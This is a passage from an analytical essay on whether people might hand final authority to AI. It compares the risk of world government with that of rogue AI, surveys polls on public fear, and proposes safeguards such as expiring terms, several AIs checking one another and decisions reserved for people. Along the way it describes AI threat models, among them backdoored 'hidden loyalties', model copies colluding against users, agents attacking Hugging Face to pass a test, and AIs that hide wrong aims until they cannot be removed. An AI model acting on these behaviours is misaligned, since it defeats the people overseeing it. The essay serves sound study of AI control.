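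The failure rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If Hanson is right about rot, it might climb steadily from zero to 1 per cent a year over two centuries and then stay there. The chance of failure would then be 22 per cent within the first hundred years, compared with 39 per cent at the constant rate, but it would reach 86 per cent within three hundred. People who judged such a government by its first century would underestimate the risk.

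The danger from many centres may also be temporary. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that humanity is living through a period of unusually high extinction risk, and that the risk will fall permanently if it survives. Someone who believes this might accept a central authority for fifty years, at a cumulative risk of 22 per cent on the constant rate, to get through the most dangerous period. This works only if the authority gives up its power afterwards.

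### Ten centres that run the same AI

Dividing the world among several centres helps only if they fail for different reasons. If ten centres each have a 0.5 per cent risk of failing every year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail within a century is about 1 in 11,000. If all ten run the same AI and every failure comes from a flaw in it, the chance is 39 per cent, the same as for a single centre.

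Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that all the centres will fail together. Engineers who study power station safety distinguish failures that affect one component from "common-cause" failures that affect all of them at once. If a tenth of each centre's risk came from the AI they shared, the shared risk would be 0.05 per cent a year. Over a century, this would give a 4.9 per cent chance of all ten failing together, more than 500 times the chance if the centres were independent.

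A bad update, a trick that works on every copy, or a hidden loyalty that a developer trained into the model before selling it could make all the copies fail together. Through a hidden loyalty, the developer could take control of ten governments by giving one instruction that all of their AIs obeyed. Copies of a model might also cooperate against their users' wishes, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on a small scale. Ten nominally sovereign powers could therefore have a single centre of control in practice.

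Independence also carries a risk, because with ten independent centres the chance that at least one fails within a century is above 99 per cent. The other nine can take in refugees and learn from the failure if it ruins only the failed centre's own territory. But if the failed centre releases an AI that can kill everyone, one failure is enough, so ten centres are more dangerous than one. This is the main reason why people who fear rogue AI and people who fear world government can recommend opposite arrangements based on the same facts.

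### The case for fearing rogue AI more

Hanson lists several advantages of world government. It could set common standards, make trade and migration easier, pay for research that benefits everyone, deal with global warming and suppress war between states. Treaties already provide some of these benefits without a final authority, but none has reliably prevented war.

The more fundamental objection is that it may not matter who rules. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, takes the same view. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that present methods will very probably give it the wrong ones,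 which makes human extinction the expected outcome.

MIRI argues that people can't hand their decisions to a friendly superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make one. The result would be the same whether a benevolent dictator, an elected world parliament or a reckless company built it. MIRI also expects little time to correct mistakes. It points out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is much easier to master than the world, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play against itself millions of times, but the example does show that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at human ability.

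Published estimates of this risk are informed guesses at best. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10 per cent within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and later that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles put the chance of extinction at at least 10 per cent. An Anthropic safety researcher recently put it above 10 per cent within the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

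Hinton's lower figure is about 0.5 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly, and the Anthropic researcher's is a little over 1 per cent. Caplan's 25 per cent for a world with one country, spread over a thousand years, is about 0.03 per cent a year. On these numbers rogue AI is by far the larger danger, at least for the next few decades, and Caplan's chapter does not support the claim that a single centre is worse. His argument assumed that fears of doomsday were exaggerated. When he finished reading the book, nuclear war was the only threat that gave him pause, and he doubted that AI was a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel.

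Caplan's figure probably understates this risk, because it covers only totalitarian governments that last a thousand years. It leaves out Hanson's contented decline and any handover to an AI that ruled gently but badly. Caplan also wrote when no machine could have run a government ministry. Anyone who thinks AI could soon make a world government possible and permanent should expect much more of the risk to fall in this century.

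### Whether takeover by people would be worse

A rogue AI might leave people alive, and a human dictator with AI might do terrible things, though the comparison so far has treated extinction by a rogue AI as the worst case. Tom Davidson, who also worked on the study of coups, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that an AI might rule better than a person who seized the world.

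He starts from the view that current AIs are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose what to reward and can monitor an AI much more closely than a society can monitor its members. But the relevant comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a person who has. The AI's training has gone wrong, and the person is probably worse than average too.

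An example with invented numbers shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose the values of people and AIs are scored so that higher is better, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. People average 0, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1. AIs average 1, because training makes them kinder, but their standard deviation is 3, because nobody knows quite what training will produce. If everyone scoring below −2 would seize power given the chance, about 2 per cent of people and 16 per cent of AIs would do it. Those AIs would average about −3.6 and those people about −2.4, so the AIs that took over would be worse than the people who did, even though AIs are better on average.

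Davidson considers a picture like this but partly rejects it. He thinks that seizing power depends less on having bad values than on being unwilling to accept limits. In the extreme case, where that unwillingness was unrelated to values, the AIs that took over would still average 1 and the people 0. He adds that people who seize power tend to be ruthless and self-absorbed, and may be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI to make fewer catastrophic blunders, although a human dictator who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

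He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, but he calls the work a rough note and gives a serious reason for doubt. Developers increasingly train AIs on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained mostly this way might use the future for something people would find worthless. A year later, agents trying to pass a test attacked Hugging Face, which fits this worry.

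Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raised several objections on the forum LessWrong. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought the argument was correct if alignment was easy and wrong if it was hard, because difficulty makes an AI takeover more likely and also makes the AI's values worse. Davidson was asking only how bad a takeover would be once it had happened, but Hubinger's point about the AI's values applies to that question too.

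Another reader disputed the claim that an AI would at least care about things people could recognise. Trained systems often learn something other than what their makers intended. In one case, a program meant to detect tumours had learned to detect the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs. Another objection was that even an AI with the wrong aims would behave well in training, so the kindness of today's AIs is weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

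The most important objection is that a human dictator would be less likely than a rogue AI to cause extinction. Hardly any human conqueror has wanted everyone dead. Most of what people want, including admiration and fear, has to come from other people, so a dictator would probably keep some alive, and their descendants might one day be free. The reply on the forum was that past conquerors needed other people to fight and work for them, while a ruler with obedient robots would not, and might come to prefer the company of AIs. This is possible but would take an unusual ruler, whereas an AI with no interest in people could cause extinction by using up the resources they live on.

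The replies seem stronger than the argument as long as alignment remains unsolved. If alignment turned out to be easy, Davidson would probably be right that the people who controlled the AI would be more dangerous than the AI itself.

In a handover, unlike in either kind of takeover, the AI would gain power because people thought it was good, rather than by fighting for it. That removes the selection for ruthlessness, which is an advantage, but it selects for AIs that look good in tests, whether or not they are good.

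### Which assumptions tip the balance

A central power that prevents rogue AI is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose it would cut the chance of extinction by rogue AI this century from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but would have the 39 per cent chance of irreversible failure calculated earlier. It would then do more harm than good if its failure were more than about 15 per cent as bad as extinction (6 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.15). Permanent tyranny over everyone would surely be worse than that. But if the centre could cut the chance of extinction from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, it would be worth having even if its failure were as bad as extinction.

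Handover is a larger risk than rogue AI if alignment is fairly easy, because few AIs would then rebel and many people would be tempted to trust one with everything. The same is true if well-defended societies could survive a single rogue AI, if wars between independent powers are rare or leave survivors who can rebuild, and if AI would make a central authority hard to remove. Someone who accepts all four conditions should worry more about who controls obedient AIs than about AIs rebelling.

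Rogue AI is the larger risk if alignment is too hard for researchers to solve before superintelligence arrives, and if one failure anywhere could kill everyone. Having many independent centres would then offer little protection, and the slow dangers that Hanson and Caplan describe would hardly have time to develop.

Alignment could also be hard without people knowing it. If they gave final authority to an AI that only seemed aligned, the handover would bring a rogue AI to power. Fear of either a single centre or a rogue AI would therefore have been a reason to refuse it.

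## Whether fear of unfriendly AI prevents a handover

People can have a good reason to refuse a handover and still agree to one. Fear of unfriendly AI would prevent a handover only if each of four steps held:

1. People see an advanced AI as an alien agent whose aims are uncertain.
2. They demand proof that its aims are good before they give it authority.
3. The proof is hard to give.
4. Voters, officials and companies therefore hold back.

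If people were as wary of AI as a householder is of a stranger who asks for the keys, few would agree to a handover, and a ban would hardly be needed. The evidence for some steps in this argument is much better than for others, and most of it comes from the United States.

### How afraid people are

More Americans took a negative view of AI than a positive one in all five random-sample surveys that Roser (2026) compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The wording still affected the results. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, when Pew described AI slightly differently, people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by only about two to one.

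In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. These answers support Roser's conclusion that most Americans see a risk to humanity, but "could potentially" covers even tiny risks. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the answers to a stricter question, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

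None of these questions was about whether AI seems alien or has uncertain aims. Someone who fears losing a job to AI, or what a dictator might do with it, could give the same answers. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, found that the main reasons people gave for opposing advanced AI were extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. An unfriendly AI could cause all three, but even a perfectly obedient one could cause enfeeblement and concentrated power.

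### What people would let an AI decide

There is stronger evidence that people want to keep the final say. A September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stayed under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

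Even proof that an AI performs better might not persuade many people to hand decisions over to it. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Eighty-one per cent wanted an AI and a human together, and 3 per cent wanted the AI alone. In the same poll, 80 per cent said they would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor (TechSpot, *Americans using AI more but fear job losses*).

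Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a summer survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who is hired, who gets a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients are treated first. For each of these decisions, about half (45 to 54 per cent) wanted AI to play no part. More people would let it assist than decide alone, with 34 per cent allowing this for hiring and 26 per cent for parole. The sample was not random, a weakness that Roser takes seriously. An online poll that anyone could join once found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent using a random sample.

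*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll that asked directly about rule by AI. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies regard as success. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Fifty-eight per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

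These people were rejecting a future in which AI had not turned on humanity. Teslo calls their answers a rejection of "AI gone right", and thinks people sense that such a future would take away the influence they now have through their work and their institutions. If so, much of the opposition to a handover does not come from fear of unfriendly AI. That weakens the four-step account as an explanation, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants people to refuse a handover, because the opposition might outlast the fear.

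The technology think tank ITIF attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). That survey led with the 69 per cent who expected superintelligent AI to be "mostly harmful", and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44 per cent) and pessimists (41 per cent) about AI's future. The two results are compatible, since someone can welcome better AI and still fear superintelligence. The choice of headline is a fair reason to be cautious about the pollster, but it doesn't make the later poll's figures wrong.

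However, 41 per cent of young adults in one survey favoured giving AI systems control of government policymaking, according to 660 AM The Answer's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*. Thirty-five per cent would let an advanced AI control all the world's largest militaries, though the stated purpose was to reduce deaths in war. Opposition to a handover may be much weaker when a question mentions a benefit, and a real campaign for a handover would focus almost entirely on benefits.

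### How much proof people require

Proof of good aims is hard to give because a dangerous AI and a safe one can behave alike in tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI's aims are wrong, and that an AI with good aims always passes its tests. If one with the wrong aims would pass 90 per cent of the time, then the chance that an AI which passed has the wrong aims is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09,

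so the test has reduced the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent. To bring it below one in a thousand, the tests would have to catch more than 99 per cent of AIs with the wrong aims.

But people often settle for much less than this. Psychologists have studied when people trust algorithms, and the two best-known sets of experiments seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and asked them to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, who was often the participant. Participants forgave human errors more easily than the model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human.

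Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. But the preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between it and their own judgement. National security professionals also took less notice of its advice than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

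The results are consistent if people trust an algorithm until they see it fail. Distrust that depends on seeing failures is a poor defence against an AI with the wrong aims that behaves well until nobody can remove it. People would see no failures from it before then, and they might be more afraid of a safe AI that makes visible mistakes.

A third experiment gives more reason to doubt that fear would prevent a handover. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if they could adjust them only slightly. Voters might therefore accept an AI government that came with an override, even if nobody could use the override in practice.

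Experiments with chatbots suggest that people can also mistake good prose for proof. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues the same year, Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the ethics columnist of *The New York Times*. People who say in polls that humans should make the major decisions may still prefer an AI's answer when they can compare it with a human's.

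### Whether voters, officials and companies hold back

Fear of AI has reached politics. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

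Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, has objected on religious grounds to handing decisions to AI. Mills reports that Moore cited the Book of Genesis and said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His argument would apply equally to an AI with perfect aims.

The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). As the headline indicates, the magazine thinks the ban would cover AI that people already use. Congress has not passed the act,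 and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The bill shows that some politicians expect fear of AI to win votes, but it would restrain developers only if it were passed and enforced.

Fear also has some influence on companies. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they feared it was adding to a public backlash. But the easiest way for a company to respond to a backlash is to talk about something else. A company giving up a profitable product because its customers feared where it led would be better evidence of restraint.

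People who fear AI keep using it. Rutgers found that 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, yet about a quarter use chatbots every day. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

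People can use AI without wanting it to govern them. At present, they seem reluctant mainly to let it make final decisions. They would be right to draw the line there, as long as everyday use did not slowly make the human decision a formality.

### Fear that leads to the wrong remedy

People who fear AI may ask for a strong human institution instead of refusing to concentrate power, as the case for a central authority over AI shows. In the AP-NORC poll, large majorities wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. A new agency independent of both parties might appeal to many of them.

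If that agency needed AI to inspect everyone else's AI, its officials could end up signing decisions they had no way to judge. The experiments on adjustable algorithms suggest that a human signature would reassure people even if it gave no one real control, so the public would believe it had refused a handover while the AI made the decisions.

Fear of a rival's AI can also outweigh fear of one's own. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans said competition with China should be a high priority for AI policy, so officials may feel this pressure more strongly than voters do.

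A general fear of AI can speed up a race to adopt it. Suppose a government expects harm of 5 if it runs its defences on its own AI, and harm of 8 if it faces a rival's AI without having its own. It therefore adopts the AI. An alarming incident then makes all advanced AI seem twice as dangerous, so the figures become 10 and 16. The advantage of adopting grows from 3 to 6, although the government now fears its own system more. Fear would restrain both sides only if each could check that the other was also holding back.

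### Fear that fades

Fear of a new machine usually weakens if nothing goes wrong. The American Automobile Association has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78 per cent in early 2017 to 63 per cent at the end of that year. It rose to 73 per cent the following spring, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

For a car, this is roughly how fear should behave, because each safe journey is some evidence that the next one will be safe. For an AI that might be waiting for its chance, it is a mistake. Suppose people start with a 10 per cent fear that an AI's aims are wrong, and assume that such an AI would reveal itself in any given year with a probability of one half. After five quiet years, their estimate would be

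(0.1 ÷ 32) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 32 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0035,

or about 0.35 per cent. But if an AI with the wrong aims would never reveal itself early, the five years have taught them nothing, and the risk is still 10 per cent.

So far, familiarity has not had this effect in the United States. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, and especially young adults, had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50 per cent of all adults. Daily users were more likely to say they understood the basics of how AI works (82 per cent, against 59 per cent of all adults), but both groups did about equally badly when asked to judge statements about it (49 and 48 per cent correct). People who feel they understand a system may find it easier to trust later, whether or not they actually understand it.

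Worry about AI also shifts with party politics. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans said so, while overall confidence had barely changed. If worry about AI depends on which party is in power, a single election could weaken it as a restraint on a handover.

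AI could speed up the change by arguing for itself. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). Persuading someone to give to charity is easier than persuading them to give up self-government. Still, a party that wanted a handover could use AI to offer every voter a patient, well-informed conversation about it, and its opponents might have to rely on AI to respond.

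Secret persuasion looks less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against the views of some of the 3,160 participants on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A government could therefore reduce the danger somewhat by requiring AI systems to disclose when they were trying to persuade, but this would not protect people from arguments they found convincing.

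Decisions can drift to AI without anyone being persuaded to hand them over. In a Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI, so they had to use it whether or not they trusted it. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the share who never used it at work fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Fear can make voters reject a proposal to put AI in charge, but a ministry that relies on AI can lose the ability to write its own budget without any such proposal being put to them.

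### When safety work makes the fall higher

Making AI safe could also remove the restraint that fear provides. Someone who refuses a handover only out of fear has no reason to refuse once they are no longer afraid, and Alexander's only condition for letting a godlike AI take over is that people are satisfied it is aligned.

Suppose people accept a handover once the risk that the AI has the wrong aims falls below 1 per cent, and that they judge this risk correctly. At 10 per cent they refuse, so the expected harm from a handover is zero. If researchers then cut the risk to 0.9 per cent, people accept, and the expected harm rises to 0.9 per cent of everything they could lose. It falls again only as the AI becomes safer. The danger from a handover is therefore greatest just after AI becomes safe enough for people to accept one.

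Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, the paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", make a more general argument that safety measures can make later failures worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. Anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. The argument about AI has four premises:

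1. A safety failure will occur. (Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. With safety measures, AI can be expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and say that anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant must decide which premise to reject. They don't object to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel is fine because a clean scalpel does not grow more dangerous over time.

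Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimist who rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also needs precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI became equally good at protecting people and at harming them, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be disastrous.

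The case for the optimist looks better with numbers. Suppose that an AI without safety measures is certain to fail early, at a cost of 10. With them it gets much further, and a later failure would cost 100. If *p* is the chance of that later failure, safety work pays when

100 × *p* < 10,

so *p* must be below 10 per cent. That is a demanding standard, and someone as pessimistic as Cappelen and colleagues would say that nobody will meet it. But the sum leaves out what people gain from an AI that works. If success were worth 50, safety work would pay when 100 × *p* − 50 × (1 − *p*) < 10, which allows *p* to be as high as 40 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this kind of objection, and call it a form of holism because it looks beyond the first failure.

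Another holist view is that people learn from failures. This could support either side, since a small early disaster might teach enough to prevent a large one, but a bigger disaster would teach more. An early failure also might not stop development. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the security problem in early July, and the agents were soon communicating again. If developers always resume after a failure, withholding safety measures adds an early disaster without preventing the later one.

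Some safety measures limit the damage when something fails. An AI in an isolated data centre with human staff ready to replace it can still go wrong, but the second premise is then less likely to hold. There is also evidence that people don't always respond to protection by taking bigger risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars drove more dangerously, and that this cancelled the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea on American seat belt laws in 2003. They found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers who wore them became more reckless.

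For a handover, the third premise depends on a choice. Chalk is dangerous only because the climber uses it to go higher, and she could use it to climb more safely at the same height. Likewise, people could respond to progress in alignment by trusting AI more with the same tasks, without giving it powers they could not take back, though they would need a reason other than fear to stop there.

### What the restraint costs

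Robin Hanson, who worries about a world government that lasts too long, thinks much of the fear of AI is prejudice. In "Defy Your Neck Hairs", he argues that people tend to distrust creatures that differ from them, and to ally with similar creatures against more different ones. Something powerful and unfamiliar can make the hair on the neck stand up. Hanson regards future AIs as humanity's descendants, "mind children" who would inherit humour, love, stories, markets and law. He thinks few moral philosophers would defend raw fear of someone whose only offence is that they might one day be different.

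People also evolved to fear predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and those fears were often correct. The resemblance that matters is in behavior, and nobody knows yet whether an AI would be grateful to people or hostile to them. It is also not obvious that an AI built by one company is the descendant of a farmer in Kenya who had no part in making it. Even parents who love their children don't let them make decisions they aren't ready for. Hanson's argument may be a good reason to treat AIs decently, but it is a much weaker reason to let them govern.

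His claim is more plausible if he means that the instinct responds to strangeness rather than danger. An AI with a warm voice, a human name and a sense of humour alarms people less than an ugly industrial robot does, though they can't tell its aims from its voice. Any company that wanted people to trust its AI would make it seem familiar. The instinct would then fail when people most needed it, and would still keep them away from useful machines that merely looked odd.

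Fear of a technology can do harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nearly half of its nuclear reactors within months, and it shut the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the early closures cost between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost power and their pollution shortened people's lives. The example also shows that public fear can hold back even a technology with an established industry for more than a decade once politicians act on it.

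How much people lose by refusing AI depends on what they refuse. In the invented example from the argument about better decisions, people got 10 of every 100 decisions wrong by themselves and 4 wrong with good AI advisers, while an AI in charge got 2 wrong. Compared with leaving the AI in charge, refusing it final authority leads to 2 more errors in every 100 decisions, and refusing its advice as well leads to 8 more. People who fear AI don't separate the two very well. Around half of the people in the Rutgers survey wanted no AI at all in decisions such as parole, where a judge could easily ignore its advice. If people withheld only the powers they could not take back, they would lose much less, and their restraint would depend less on how strange the AI seemed.

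### What would show that the restraint works

A pollster could test whether fear of unfriendly AI is the main reason people oppose a handover. Half of a random sample would answer a question about living under a superintelligent AI, and the other half would answer it after reading that independent researchers had proved the AI's aims to be good. If opposition was 59 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, most of it would come from fear, and progress in alignment could remove it. If opposition was still 55 per cent in the second group, people would be defending self-government for its own sake, as Governor Moore does, and their opposition would be harder to reduce.

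AP-NORC and Quinnipiac asked their questions in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when news about AI was frightening. Similar answers to the same questions after three years without a serious incident would be good evidence that the fear does not depend on recent bad news. The share of voters who put AI among their top issues also matters, because politicians can usually ignore these voters when they make up only 6 per cent.

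The sacrifices people make to avoid a handover are better evidence that fear restrains them than their answers to polls. Fear would be working as a restraint if a government declined to make an AI's decisions binding even though the AI had outperformed its officials, and kept declining after a rival country had gone ahead. It would also be working if companies paid for staff trained to replace their AI while competitors saved money by not employing such staff.

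Finally, auditors could check whether human reviewers still scrutinize the AI's recommendations. If an agency's officials approve 9,999 of every 10,000, the AI might be excellent, or the officials might have stopped looking. An auditor could add 100 deliberately flawed recommendations and count how many the officials caught. If they caught 90, people would still be making the decisions, but if they caught only 2, the handover would have happened even though fear of AI had kept the officials in their jobs.

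## Ways to rely on AI while people keep the final say

Several proposals would let people rely on very capable AI without giving it final authority. Each should be judged by whether people could still take authority back after ten years of use. That would require not only a legal right to dismiss the AI, but also enough people who still know how to do its work and some information that doesn't come from it.

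RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes an attempt to model this kind of loss with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The researchers added AIs to decision-making groups and counted the people and AIs in the "decisive coalitions", the sets of members who get their way whenever they all agree. In a council of nine that decides by majority, any five members form such a coalition. If AIs hold four seats, the five people can still win every vote if they agree. If AIs hold five, the four people need an AI's support to win any vote, even though they still attend and vote as before.

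### Authority that expires

The simplest safeguard is a term of office. A legislature could let an AI set hospital budgets for five years, after which that power would return to people unless members voted to renew the AI's term. Alexander's more limited designs, such as an AI president, could include a similar term.

But legislators can get used to renewing a power. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in March 2006.

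A renewal vote also means little if nobody could replace the AI. Suppose that 1,000 officials can do the AI's job when the AI takes over, that a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and that the government hires no replacements. About 590 remain after five years and 349 after ten. If the work needs 500 people, the government could carry out a vote against renewal after five years but not after ten.

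A government could prevent this by hiring replacements and running drills. If officials did the work without AI for two weeks a year, the country would lose about 4 per cent of the AI's benefit and learn whether they could still do the work themselves. Armed forces already give up time to maintain backup skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. With regular drills, a term of office could pass the ten-year test.

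### AIs that check one another

A government could also buy AIs from different makers and have them check one another's work. Suppose three AIs answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least two of them would be wrong on the same question about 0.12 per cent of the time. They would disagree on about 6 questions in 100. Officials could decide those themselves, which would give them regular practice, though only on the hardest cases.

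If all three AIs make the same mistake, no disagreement will alert people to it, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. AIs that can communicate might also cooperate against the people they work for, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, bases a broader version of this idea on the founders of the United States, who set ambitious people and institutions against one another. One of them, James Madison, doubted that written guarantees, which he called "parchment barriers", would prevent tyranny. Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. He doesn't want maximum decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced.

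Ball would also require that any high-stakes AI action affecting a bystander's safety or property be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. That would keep people in a system that might otherwise consist of AIs supervising AIs. But responsible people still have to understand what they are responsible for. For example, if three AIs disagreed about a tax code that no official had read for ten years, the officials could only choose which AI to believe.

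### Decisions that stay with people

Another approach is to list the decisions that AI may never make. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House's account, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI 2040* recommends the opposite, at least once people are very certain that AI is aligned. The presidents' statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections, but it shows that two rival powers could agree on a limit while competing over AI.

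Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

Giving people the final say is not enough if they can't check the information they base decisions on. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was able to judge correctly because he understood the system's weaknesses and had a second source of information.

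A president who receives a similar warning may have ten minutes or less to respond. If one AI interprets the satellite images, estimates the enemy's intentions and recommends a reply, the president still makes the decision but has no independent basis for rejecting the recommendation. To pass the ten-year test, a country would need separate sensors and officers who could read them without the AI.

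### A ceiling on how far AI can outgrow people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit its capability. The central argument, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), is that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Sparrow's objection to a benevolent master, though it comes from a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

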